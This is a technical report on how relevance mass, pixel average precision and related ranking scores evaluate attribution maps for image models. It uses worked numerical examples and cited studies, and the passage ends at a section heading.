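# Relevance mass and concentration measures for attribution maps, and why they diverge from pixel-level accuracy

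## Attribution maps and the ways they are scored

An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, is an array with one score for each pixel of an image. Each score, called the pixel's relevance, estimates how much that pixel contributed to a model's output. The output is usually a single number, such as an image classifier's score for the class "horse". Relevance can be negative, which means that the pixel counted against the output. Researchers draw the array as a coloured overlay on the image. Some methods score square patches instead of pixels and then stretch the coarse grid to the size of the image.

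People make attribution maps because a classifier's accuracy does not show what the classifier depends on. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on a public set of scans. Earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour is enough to predict the type in that set, so high accuracy does not establish that a network depends on the tumour. An attribution map is meant to show what the network depends on, but the map is an estimate and can look sensible even when it is wrong.

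### How methods make a map

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces the early attribution methods to a 2013 paper on gradients by Simonyan and colleagues and a 2014 paper on occlusion by Zeiler and Fergus. Dozens of variants now exist, and most belong to one of four families.

Gradient methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, so a pixel gets high relevance if a small change in its value would change the score a lot. Perturbation methods alter the image and run the model again. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and measures that patch's relevance by how much the score falls. Attention methods work on transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them according to tables of weights. These methods combine the weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final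 result. Class-activation methods, such as Grad-CAM, add together the grids of activations from a late layer of the network, giving more weight to the grids that affect the class score most.

The families of methods produce maps that differ in sign and resolution. Grad-CAM sets every negative total to zero, while many gradient methods return both positive and negative relevance. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen methods on eight networks. On several of those networks, the class-activation map is a seven-by-seven grid for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. To put all the maps on one scale, the researchers took the absolute value of every score and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. This is convenient, but it makes a pixel that counted strongly against the class look the same as one that counted strongly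 for it.

### Target masks and area share

To check a map against something outside it, an evaluator needs a target mask, the set of pixels the evaluator marks as the region the map ought to highlight. In the brain-scan study, experienced radiologists had outlined the tumour in each of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Nishankar and colleagues used ImageNet-S, a collection of photographs with silhouettes of the objects in them. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered artificial scenes of simple solid shapes, paired each with questions about it, and used masks that cover the shapes each question concerns.

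The area share is the fraction of all pixels that lie inside the target mask. It sets the chance level, which is the score a map can reach without any information. If relevance is spread evenly over the image, a mask that covers 18% of the pixels contains 18% of the relevance. The silhouettes that Nishankar and colleagues used cover 18% of the image on average, while the tightest upright rectangles around the same objects cover 59%. Replacing silhouettes with boxes therefore more than triples the chance level, even though the maps stay the same.

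Scoring a map against a mask also assumes that the evidence lies where the evaluator drew it. Arras and colleagues doubt this for ordinary photographs, because classifiers use backgrounds as well as objects. They cite earlier experiments in which networks failed to recognise a cow on a beach and found a "herd of sheep" on a green hillside with no sheep. Their artificial scenes place every shape on the same plain grey surface, so a model can learn nothing from the background. Even then, they assume only that most of the relevance should land on the right shapes. A classifier may need only part of an object, and a map that marks only that part should not score lower for leaving out the rest.

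### Three questions about one map

Localisation is the agreement between an attribution map and a target mask, by any measure. Relevance mass is the share of the map's relevance that falls inside the mask. Pixel average precision (pixel AP) also measures localisation, but it uses only the order of the pixels when ranked by relevance. For the same mask, the two measures can rank two maps differently.

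Concentration is how few pixels hold most of a map's relevance, wherever those pixels lie. An evaluator can compute it from the map alone, with no mask and no further use of the model. Papers use different names for it. Nishankar and colleagues list it under complexity and compute it with a Gini-style coefficient, a measure of inequality. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) also uses the Gini coefficient but calls the property sparsity, and *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) treats a more focused map as a smaller and hence less complex explanation. All three works measure faithfulness separately. The word "concentrated" causes some confusion because authors also use it for relevance that gathers inside a marked region, which is called localisation in this report. Akter and colleagues, for example, describe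 maps that become "more concentrated within annotated regions".

Faithfulness is agreement between a map and what the model's output depends on. To measure it, the evaluator has to test the model itself, usually by deleting the pixels that the map ranks highest and recording how far the model's score falls. Akter and colleagues consider a map faithful if the regions it ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful map identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. If a model uses two regions and a map marks only one of them, the map meets the looser definition but not the stricter one.

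Two models that both recognise horses well can have very different attribution maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained two such models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image's local features. On a horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while most of the relevance in the Fisher-vector model's map was in the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source. About one in five of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector model's "horse" decision weakened considerably and the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model switched from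 "car" to "horse".

With the outline of the horse as the target mask, the Fisher-vector model's map scores very badly on localisation, yet it is tightly focused and the two interventions support it. If the network's map for the same photograph were presented as an explanation of the Fisher-vector model, it would score well on localisation but be false. Lapuschkin and colleagues judged the focus by eye and did not compute a concentration score. Their cuts also show that the tag mattered to the model, but not that nothing else did. In this case, the map overlapped poorly with the horse because the model relied on the tag. But a low localisation score alone is not enough to determine whether the map, the model or the mask is at fault, and the cutting and pasting were needed to find out.

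### A study of maps for an AI-image detector

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) scores one set of maps for both localisation and faithfulness on the same photographs, so a reader can compare the measures directly. The photographs are of the kind customers attach to marketplace reviews. Platforms approve refunds based on such pictures, and generative models have made them almost free to forge. A detector can flag a forgery, but it outputs only a single number, and a moderator who rejects a refund needs evidence to show if the customer appeals. The researchers wanted to know whether an attribution map could serve as that evidence.

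Their detector estimates the probability that a generative model produced a photograph. A pretrained image encoder with fixed weights turns the picture into a list of features. The researchers add 44 hand-designed statistics of the pixel grid, which they call forensic features, and train a small neural network to convert the combined list into one score. The dataset contains 169,751 genuine review photographs, all from one marketplace, and 16,776 synthetic images from ten generators. The encoder receives only the central square of each picture, and the maps cover that square.

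The two relevant versions of the detector differ in how the researchers prepared the training images. The genuine photographs were originally WebP files and the synthetic ones were JPEGs, so a model could do very well by telling the formats apart. The researchers first re-encoded only the synthetic images as WebP, but a model could then detect the re-encoding instead. They trained the first-fix detector on these files. They then put both classes through the same final resizing and encoding, and trained the detector they eventually selected on the resulting corpus. It has the same encoder and forensic features as the first-fix detector.

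For localisation, the study uses 368 locally edited photographs, each paired with the original picture and a mask of the region that the team asked an editing tool to change. The tool inserted an object in 183 of them and repainted a marked region, a technique called inpainting, in the other 185. The median edit covers 8.4% of the frame and the largest covers 71%. Many edits start from the same or nearly the same background, and the researchers count only 217 distinct scenes. Treating the edits as 368 independent observations would overstate the certainty of the results, so on runs that cover the whole set the researchers compute confidence intervals by resampling scenes.

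These masks mark the requested edit, but the tools sometimes changed pixels outside it. In the median photograph with an inserted object, 34.5% of the changed area lies outside the mask, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the two inpainting tools. A deeper problem is that the detector learned to separate genuine photographs from wholly generated ones, while the local edits serve as a diagnostic. Kuturin and colleagues argue that the evidence of synthesis is a statistical texture that runs across the frame, whereas a horse or a tumour sits in one place. A map that accurately outlines the edited object may therefore miss what drove the detector's score.

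The main run applies 18 maps to the selected detector, using 200 of the edited photographs and 60 fully generated images. The generated images contain no local edit, so the researchers use them only to test faithfulness. The run's confidence intervals come from resampling individual frames, which makes them narrower than if whole scenes were resampled. Nine of the maps come from published methods in the four families above, including occlusion, attention rollout and three methods related to Grad-CAM. Six are the team's own. One of these, region_ensemble, merges three other maps and fits the result to superpixels, which are small connected groups of similar pixels that tend to follow the edges of objects.

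The remaining three are trivial controls that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre of the frame, and the edges in the image. The researchers accept a method on a given measure only if the confidence interval for its advantage over the best control on that measure lies wholly above zero.

Besides the main run, there is an earlier benchmark of fifteen maps on the first-fix detector, with 100 edited photographs and 60 generated images. There are also several runs over all 368 edits, some of which score region_ensemble as a moderator would see it, after a display floor has set the lowest 80% of relevance values to zero.

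These results come from one preprint on one kind of task and may not carry over to classifiers that recognise objects. The researchers call the mask set the weakest part of their work, and they treat every localisation score as meaningful only for comparing methods on those masks. The code repository does not include the raw outputs of individual runs, so an outside reader can check the procedure but cannot recompute the numbers.

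## How relevance mass is computed

Arras and colleagues proposed relevance mass in 2020 under the name relevance mass accuracy, and a journal published their work in 2022. If R(p) is the relevance of pixel p, the formula is:

relevance mass = (sum of R(p) over the pixels in the target mask) / (sum of R(p) over all pixels)

The result lies between 0 and 1 as long as no R(p) is negative. Most attribution methods return maps that need processing before they can be summed. An evaluator has to reduce the colour channels to one value per pixel, decide how to handle negative relevance, and align the map with the mask. Each step can change the score, and not all researchers do them the same way.

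### An example with 100 pixels

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 10 of them in the target mask, and its map already has one non-negative score per pixel.

| Number of pixels | Location | Relevance of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | target | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | background | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 5 | target | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 75 | background | 0.2 | 15.0 |

The target holds 7.5 of the 31.5 total relevance, so the relevance mass is 0.238. The target covers 0.10 of the area, so it holds more than twice the relevance it would get from an even spread. Each of the 75 faint background pixels has only a fifth of the relevance of the brightest target pixels, but together they hold twice as much as the whole target. A large background can therefore lower the score even when each of its pixels has little relevance.

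Relevance mass does not depend on how relevance is spread within the target. If a single target pixel held all 7.5 and the other nine held none, the relevance mass would still be 0.238. Arras and colleagues wanted this property. Earlier evaluators often thresholded the map and computed intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the thresholded map and the mask divided by the number in at least one of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the map in the table scores 10/25, or 0.40, while the version with one bright target pixel scores 1/25, or 0.04.

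Relevance mass does not penalize a map for leaving part of the object's outline empty. It requires only that most of the relevance lie on the object, the assumption that Arras and colleagues made for their artificial scenes. Their other measure, rank accuracy, rests on the same assumption but uses the ranking of pixels by relevance. Because it tolerates gaps, relevance mass also does not show when a map omits something the model used. If a model uses a horse's head and legs, a map that marks only the head can still score 1.

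Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves relevance mass unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant changes it. An evaluator may subtract a map's lowest value when rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. In the example, this subtracts 0.2 from every pixel. The target then holds 5.5 of a total of 11.5, and relevance mass doubles to 0.478, although the order of the pixels stays the same.

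### From three colour channels to one value

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and a gradient method returns a derivative for each, so the evaluator has to pool three scores into one. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way of doing this and tried ten. Four of them set negative channel scores to zero first and otherwise pool the scores in the same ways as the other six.

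Suppose a pixel scores +3 in red, −2 in green and −1 in blue. Adding the three scores gives 0, so the pixel disappears from the map. Setting the negative scores to zero before adding gives 3, while adding the squares gives 14. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* that squaring also removes the sign.

For each attribution method and measure, Arras and colleagues report the pooling that scored highest, so the published figures are best cases. A method's relevance mass and rank accuracy may also come from different poolings, and therefore from different maps. A gap between the two figures does not necessarily mean that the measures differ on the same map.

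The search also tried more configurations of some methods than of others, which gave those methods more chances at a high score. Grad-CAM returns a single non-negative channel and needs no pooling. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came in four versions with five noise levels and four sample sizes. If the researchers crossed all of these with the ten poolings, they tried 800 configurations of SmoothGrad. Arras and colleagues state that they tuned the methods on the benchmark itself, and that someone who uses a method in practice has no such measure to tune against. That person has to choose a pooling without knowing which works best and should expect a lower score.

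### What to do with negative relevance

After pooling, the map may still contain negative values, which can break the formula if left in. Integrated Gradients, for example, accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline image, typically a black one, to the real image. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two images, so the denominator can be negative, and it is close to zero when the two outputs are similar.

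Two six-pixel maps, each with two pixels in the target, show how much relevance mass depends on the remedy. Map A has +6 and −2 in the target and +2, +1, −4 and −1 in the background. Map B has +3 on each target pixel and +1 on each background pixel.

| Treatment of negative values | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 4/2 = 2.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Set them to zero | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
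| Take absolute values | 8/16 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Square every value | 40/62 = 0.65 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| Score them separately (Dual-Polarity Precision) | 0.69 | 0.30 |

If the evaluator keeps negative values, map A scores 2.00, which is meaningless as a share. Map A scores higher than map B if the evaluator sets negatives to zero, but lower if they take absolute values or squares.

Kuturin and colleagues count only positive relevance. So does the energy-based pointing game, which comes from the work on Score-CAM, a class-activation method. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, use it to measure the proportion of positive relevance that falls within the target's bounding box. Despite its name, the metric does not locate the map's highest pixel.

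Counting only positive relevance is suitable for measuring where a map places the evidence for a class, but it does not penalize a method for pixels it scores at or below zero. Danese and colleagues' method benefits from this. It searches a large image in ever smaller squares, and when it finds small squares that raise the class score, it ranks those first and gives the rest of the image non-positive scores. On two sets of industrial photographs with marked defects, it scored 0.648 and 0.895. When the researchers restored the original scores outside the selected squares, the results fell to 0.620 and 0.865. The non-positive scores therefore gave the method a small advantage, but it still led the other perturbation methods without it.

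Absolute values are used instead to measure whether relevance of either sign landed where it should not. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) study networks that output a vector, then apply a fixed final step that keeps its direction and discards its length. In their test images, one half sets the direction and the other sets only the length, so the second half cannot affect the prediction. Any relevance there is an error, whatever its sign. They define the attribution mass ratio as the fraction of absolute relevance on the half that sets the direction, with 0.5 as the chance level. Standard attribution put up to 72% of its relevance on the irrelevant half, giving a ratio as low as 0.28.

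Cedro and Chlebus keep both signs but score them separately, in a measure they call Dual-Polarity Precision. It is the average of two shares:

positive share = positive relevance inside the mask / (all positive relevance + ε)

negative share = negative relevance outside the mask / (all negative relevance + ε)

The formula uses the absolute value of negative relevance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Map A has a positive share of 6/9 and a negative share of 5/7, which average to 0.69. A map scores higher when its evidence against the class lies outside the object. However, a correct map may still show negative relevance inside the object, for example where part of a horse looks like part of a donkey.

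If a signed map's relevance is scattered at random across an image and the mask covers a share a of the area, about a of the positive relevance falls inside the mask and about 1 − a of the negative relevance falls outside it, so the two shares average about 0.5 for any mask. Cedro and Chlebus applied three signed gradient methods to eleven networks on three datasets, two of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. All 99 average scores lay between 0.495 and 0.504. They acknowledge that the measure barely distinguished between the networks for these methods.

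A map without negative relevance can score at most 0.5, because its negative share is 0 divided by ε, which is 0. This is why map B gets 0.30 in the table. On the COVID X-rays, Grad-CAM scored between 0.097 and 0.149, compared with 0.5 for the signed methods. Doubling Grad-CAM's scores to correct for the lower maximum gives its ordinary relevance mass, about 0.19 to 0.30. The masks cover 18% of the image on average, so at best the maps did somewhat better than an even spread of relevance. Dual-Polarity Precision is therefore unsuitable for comparing a signed method with a positive-only one.

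### Lining up the map and the mask

Stretching a coarse grid, such as Grad-CAM's, to the size of the mask can misplace relevance at the object's edge. If an object covers 40% of a cell and the evaluator copies the cell's value to all its pixels, only 40% of that cell's relevance counts as inside the object, even if the object caused all of it. Arras and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells and can also spread relevance across the object's outline. Small objects lose a larger share of their relevance this way than large ones.

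Cropping can cause a larger error. Kuturin and colleagues' maps cover only the central square of each photograph, but in the run they first reported, they stretched each map over the whole photograph. In a photograph 300 pixels wide and 400 high, the square covers rows 50 to 350. An object at row 100 lies 50 rows below the top of the square. Stretching the map from 300 rows to 400 moves the object's relevance to about row 67, 33 rows too high.

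The researchers corrected the placement and rescored the same maps on all 368 edited photographs, using the same first-fix detector and masks. The largest change was in compact_region, one of their own methods, which looks for the smallest region whose removal still shifts the detector's score. Its relevance mass rose from 0.289 to 0.402.

Part of this rise is unrelated to the quality of the map, because the random-noise control also went up, from 0.124 to 0.172. A stretched map places some of its relevance on strips that the detector never received. In a photograph with sides in the ratio 3:4, the central square covers three quarters of the picture, so an edit wholly inside it takes up a one-third larger share of the square than of the full frame. Kuturin and colleagues observe that the correction helped the real methods more than the random map in absolute terms, but compact_region scored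 2.3 times as high as random noise both before and after.

Other comparisons did change. The region_ensemble map and the centred blob had tied at 0.171, but after the correction the map scored 0.234 and the blob 0.222. A fixed shift affects maps differently depending on where their relevance lies, so dividing by the random control's score does not undo the error.

### Adding up the relevance inside the target

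The numerator depends on which pixels the evaluator counts as inside the mask. In the artificial scenes used by Arras and colleagues, some questions have several defensible masks. For a question about how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the narrowest mask covers only the cube, a wider one adds the objects to be counted, and the widest covers every object in the scene. The researchers use the widest mask as a weak check that relevance lands on objects at all.

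For a non-negative map, adding pixels to the mask never lowers the numerator and doesn't change the denominator. The score therefore rises or stays the same when a wider reading of the question enlarges the mask. A given high score is weaker evidence with the widest mask than with the narrowest.

The bounding box in the energy-based pointing game has the same effect. Suppose the smallest box around the target in the 100-pixel example also includes five of the background pixels with relevance 0.6. The numerator rises from 7.5 to 10.5 and the score from 0.238 to 0.333. A box takes far less work to draw than an outline, but scores computed with the two are not interchangeable.

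Danese and colleagues also use a test that needs no outline. They join four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, so every target has an area share of exactly 0.25, and measure how much of the positive relevance for one class falls in that class's quarter. The test can show whether relevance falls in the right photograph, but it counts relevance anywhere in that photograph as correct, including in the background.

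### Dividing by the total

Some researchers report the share of relevance that falls outside the target. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, call this the false positive attribution rate and define it as 1 minus relevance mass accuracy. They compare baseline images for Integrated Gradients on three kinds of medical data. On pressure recordings from the oesophagus, the rate was 0.85 with an all-zero baseline and 0.72 with the best of their generated healthy versions of the input. They describe this as a reduction of up to 15%, which is equivalent to a rise in relevance mass from 0.15 to 0.28, or 87%. The absolute difference is 0.13 for both measures, so it is safer to compare between papers.

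Geiger and colleagues first cap each map at its 99.9th percentile so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate the total. Their images measure 512 by 512 pixels, so the cap affects about 262 pixels in each. It lowers relevance mass when the extreme values lie inside the target and raises it when they lie outside.

The division fails when a map has no positive relevance, because the positive-only version becomes zero divided by zero. Kuturin and colleagues encountered this problem with RISE, a perturbation method that hides random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output. They had every method explain the detector's raw score, which is negative when the detector leans towards "genuine". If all the weights are negative, the resulting map is negative everywhere.

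In the main run, RISE produced positive relevance on only 5 of the 200 edited photographs. Its published relevance mass of 0.088 is an average over those five, and the researchers do not rank the method on it. With the first-fix detector, the 96 photographs without positive relevance were exactly the 96 whose edits the detector had missed. The selected detector caught 75 of the 200 edits, so missed edits cannot fully explain the lack of positive relevance in that case. The choice of output also matters, because weighting the masks by probability, which is never negative, would have given RISE positive relevance on practically every photograph.

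Taking absolute values would avoid the zero denominator but could reverse the ranking of pixels in such a map. If a target pixel has a relevance of −1 and a background pixel has −3, the target pixel ranks higher, but after taking absolute values it has only a quarter of the total relevance.

Kuturin and colleagues handle undefined scores by reporting results in two ways. Their conditional average leaves out invalid maps and maps without positive relevance. Their end-to-end average counts those maps, and every edit the detector missed, as zero. This prevents a method from looking good by producing maps only for easy images. Scoring the 195 empty RISE maps as zero would cut RISE's relevance mass from 0.088 to about 0.002. But the end-to-end average also depends heavily on the detector. The pixel AP of region_ensemble fell from 0.466 to 0.200 under this rule, although that method returned a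 usable map for every photograph.

Leaving out empty maps can also mean comparing methods on different images. In the corrected run on 368 photographs, compact_region had a usable map for 350 and the trivial controls had one for all of them. Counting the missing 18 as zero would lower compact_region's relevance mass from 0.402 to roughly 0.38, still well above the best control's 0.261. The choice of average doesn't change the conclusion here, but it almost entirely determines the result for RISE. A relevance mass score should therefore be reported with the number of maps used to compute it.

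A software fault can also produce a blank map. In the earlier benchmark, a method that combines attention weights with gradients returned zero for every pixel of all 100 edited photographs, because the software supplied no gradients for the attention weights. Kuturin and colleagues caught this because they check for blank maps, and they report no localisation score for the method. With a small constant in the denominator, like the one Cedro and Chlebus use, the positive share of a blank map is 0, the same as for a map with all its relevance outside the target.

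## How pixel average precision and other ranking scores are computed

Pixel average precision (pixel AP) uses a map's scores only to rank the pixels and measures how well that ranking separates target from background, whereas relevance mass adds the scores up. Choe, Oh and colleagues introduced pixel AP in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) for models that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. Pixel AP takes every threshold into account, but another way to evaluate such models was to apply the same fixed threshold to every map. Choe and colleagues call this misleading because the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the model's architecture, so a fixed one can put some methods at a disadvantage.

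### Precision and recall over pixels

At a given threshold, the evaluator selects every pixel whose relevance is at or above it and computes two fractions:

precision = (selected pixels in the target mask) / (all selected pixels)

recall = (selected pixels in the target mask) / (all pixels in the target mask)

The evaluator then lowers the threshold through all the values in the map, from highest to lowest. Recall starts at 0 and can only rise or stay the same, while precision can move either way. Pixel AP weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

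pixel AP = sum over thresholds of (recall − previous recall) × precision

The 100-pixel map from the previous section has four distinct values and therefore four thresholds.

| Threshold | Pixels selected | In the target | Precision | Recall | Gain in recall × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 |
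| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 × 0.10 = 0 |

The pixel AP is 0.70. The 15 background pixels at 0.6 lower it by 0.30 because they rank above half of the target pixels and reduce the precision when that half enters. The 75 faint pixels don't affect it, since recall has already reached 1 when they enter, although they made up almost half of the total in the relevance mass calculation.

Mistakes at the top of the ranking lower pixel AP more than mistakes further down. If the 15 background pixels ranked above the whole target instead of between its two halves, the pixel AP would be 0.5 × 5/20 + 0.5 × 10/25 = 0.325.

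### Tied pixels

Tied pixels enter together because the definition includes every pixel "at or above" the threshold, a condition that *Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization* (2021) includes in its formula for precision. The five target pixels at 0.5 therefore all enter at a precision of 10/25. A program that admitted them one at a time would use 6/21, 7/22 and so on up to 10/25, and would return an average precision of 0.67 instead of 0.70.

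The difference is much larger for a uniform map, in which all 100 pixels tie. There is only one threshold, with a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so the pixel AP is 0.10. If a program broke the ties by pixel storage order, the AP could range from 0.06, if the target pixels were stored last, to 1.00, if they were stored first.

The way a program computes the area under the precision-recall curve can also introduce error. The documentation for *average_precision_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives the sum above and warns that joining the points with straight lines can be too optimistic. By convention, the curve often starts at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. A straight line from there to the uniform map's only point encloses an area of 0.55, more than five times the map's pixel AP. Straight lines can also give a value that is too low, as they do for the example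 map, where the result is 0.66. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, report that common programs give different values for this area, so the calculation used should be stated with any published score.

### What a map needs for a high score

A map reaches a pixel AP of 1 only if every target pixel ranks above every background pixel, so leaving out any part of the target lowers its pixel AP. Suppose the target covers 10% of the image, and a map gives a score of 1 to half of the target and 0 to everything else. Its relevance mass is 1, but its pixel AP is only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, because the unmarked half of the target ties with the whole background. More generally, if such a map marks a fraction r of a target that covers a fraction a of the image, its pixel AP is r + (1 − r)a.

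If a single target pixel in the 100-pixel example holds all of the target's relevance, relevance mass is unchanged, but pixel AP falls from 0.70 to 0.19. The lower score is justified if the model used the whole object, because the map then misses most of the evidence. If the model used only that one pixel, the map is right and the mask is too large, but pixel AP is just as low.

As with relevance mass, a uniform map's pixel AP equals the area share. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a Python package for scoring attributions on time series, provides a normalised version that removes the effect of the target's size. One simple normalisation subtracts the area share and divides by 1 minus the area share, so a uniform map scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. The example map would then score 0.67.

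Pixel AP also requires an outline of the target, not just a box around it. A box includes some background in its corners, so the score would penalize a map for correctly ranking those corners low. Choe and colleagues therefore use a different score for datasets that have only boxes, which compares the annotated box with one drawn around the map's high-scoring pixels.

### Signs, coarse grids and empty masks

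Kuturin and colleagues rank pixels by their signed value, so evidence against the class ranks last. The treatment of negative values affects pixel AP even though the score doesn't sum relevance. Map A from the previous section has +6 and −2 in the target and +2, +1, −4 and −1 in the background. Its pixel AP is 0.70 with signed values, 0.67 if the evaluator first sets negatives to zero, and 0.75 with absolute values.

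Signed ranking gives even a map without positive relevance a pixel AP, but Kuturin and colleagues exclude such maps from their conditional averages. RISE's pixel AP of 0.459 in the main run is therefore an average over the same five photographs as its relevance mass, with a confidence interval of 0.295 to 0.631.

If an evaluator enlarges a coarse map by copying each cell's value to all its pixels, all the pixels in a cell tie. If an object lies entirely within the top cell and fills 40% of it, the AP cannot exceed 0.40, even though a map at that resolution could not locate the object any better. Kuturin and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which breaks most of these ties. The ranking inside a cell then depends on the values of neighbouring cells, not on a finer measurement of the model. They also compute a patch AP on the method's original grid, where a cell counts as target if the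 mask covers at least half of it. This avoids interpolation but makes the target's outline coarser.

If the mask is empty, recall is zero divided by zero. Kuturin and colleagues record no score then, so that a map cannot get "a free 1.0". The mask could be empty if, for example, an edit lay wholly outside the central square that the detector receives.

### One image at a time or all pixels together

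*Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2021) describes two ways to compute pixel AP for a whole dataset. The evaluator can score each image separately and average the results, or pool the pixels of all images into one ranking. Pooling helps a user who wants to choose one threshold for all images, but it requires the maps to share a scale.

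Suppose two images each have one target pixel and one background pixel, with scores of 10 and 5 in the first image and 1 and 0.5 in the second. Each image has a pixel AP of 1, so the average is 1. If the pixels from both images are pooled into one ranking, the first image's background pixel ranks above the second image's target pixel, and pixel AP falls to 0.83. Dividing each map by its highest score before pooling would bring pixel AP back to 1. Kuturin and colleagues score each image separately, so differences in scale between maps do not affect their results.

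### Rank accuracy

Rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues proposed together with relevance mass, uses a single cutoff. If the target mask contains K pixels, the evaluator takes the K pixels with the highest relevance and computes the share that lie in the mask. In the example, K is 10. The top ten are the five brightest target pixels and five of the background pixels at 0.6, so the rank accuracy is 0.5. Precision and recall both equal rank accuracy at this cutoff, because both divide by K.

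Rank accuracy does not depend on the order of the pixels on either side of the cutoff. If the five remaining target pixels moved up to places 11 to 15, or down to the last five places, rank accuracy would stay at 0.5, but pixel AP would be 0.83 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

Rank accuracy reaches 1 only when the top K pixels are exactly those in the mask, even though Arras and colleagues meant both of their measures to tolerate gaps. The target's weaker pixels can still have very little relevance, as long as they outrank the background.

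Their formula for the top K assumes all the scores differ and gives no rule for ties. For the map that marks half of the target and gives zero to everything else, five of the top ten places go to pixels that tie at zero. Depending on how the program sorts them, the rank accuracy can range from 0.5 to 1.0. Drawing the five at random gives 0.53 on average.

### The pointing game

The pointing game checks only the highest-ranked pixel. If that pixel lies in the target, the image counts as a hit, and a method's score is the proportion of images that are hits. The example map scores a hit because its brightest pixels are all in the target. It would still score a hit if the other nine target pixels ranked last. Each image contributes only a hit or a miss, so the score needs a large sample, but RISE's 0.800 in Kuturin and colleagues' main run is four hits out of five images.

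Ties for the top pixel need an explicit rule. Danese and colleagues point out that if an evaluator counts a hit whenever any tied pixel lies in the target, a uniform map scores 1.000. Maps made of large blocks also benefit, because a top block needs to overlap the target at only one pixel. Danese and colleagues therefore draw the top pixel at random from the tied pixels and report the expected result. On one dataset, they calculate this exactly as the share of tied pixels that lie in the target. On the others, they average over 20 random orders, using the same orders for every method. Under this rule, a uniform map scores the target's share of the area, which is 0.10 in the example.

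In the original pointing game, a top pixel up to 15 pixels from the target also counted as a hit. Danese and colleagues drop this tolerance because it favours coarse maps and because its relative size changes with image resolution. The smallest targets in their artificial scenes are 16 pixels wide, and a 15-pixel margin would enlarge the area that counts as a hit from 256 pixels to about 1,900.

### Comparing pairs of pixels

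Danese and colleagues also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target pixel outranks a randomly chosen background pixel, with a tie counting as half. In the example, five target pixels outrank all 90 background pixels and the other five outrank 75 of them, so the AUROC is 0.917. A uniform map scores 0.5 regardless of target size.

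AUROC becomes less informative when the target is tiny. Adding 900 faint background pixels to the example would raise AUROC to 0.992 but leave pixel AP at 0.70. To keep distant background from dominating the score, Danese and colleagues compare the target only with a window around it. They extend the target's bounding box on each side by four times the square root of the target's area, so a target 100 pixels square gets a window 900 pixels square.

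Unlike the pointing game, AUROC depends on the ranking of pixels far below the top. Danese and colleagues' method searches for important squares, then uses a separate regression to rank the rest of the image. Removing the regression lowered AUROC by 0.120 on one set of industrial photographs. It did not change the pointing game score on their artificial scenes, because the search had already determined the top pixel.

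### Scores that depend only on order

Within a single image, pixel AP, rank accuracy, the pointing game and AUROC depend only on how the attribution values rank the pixels, including any ties. Changing the example's four values from 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 would change relevance mass but none of these scores.

In Danese and colleagues' maps, restoring the original scores outside the selected squares lowered the share of positive relevance inside the target's box. It could not change the pointing game score or AUROC, because all the pixels stayed in the same order.

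## What maps that ignore the model score

A map that gives every pixel the same relevance contains no information about the model, yet its relevance mass and pixel AP both equal the target's share of the image area. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with that share. A relevance mass of 0.30 is six times the uniform map's score when the target covers 5% of the image, but about half the uniform map's score when the target is a box covering 59%, the average for the boxes in Nishankar and colleagues' photographs.

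### Correcting for the area share

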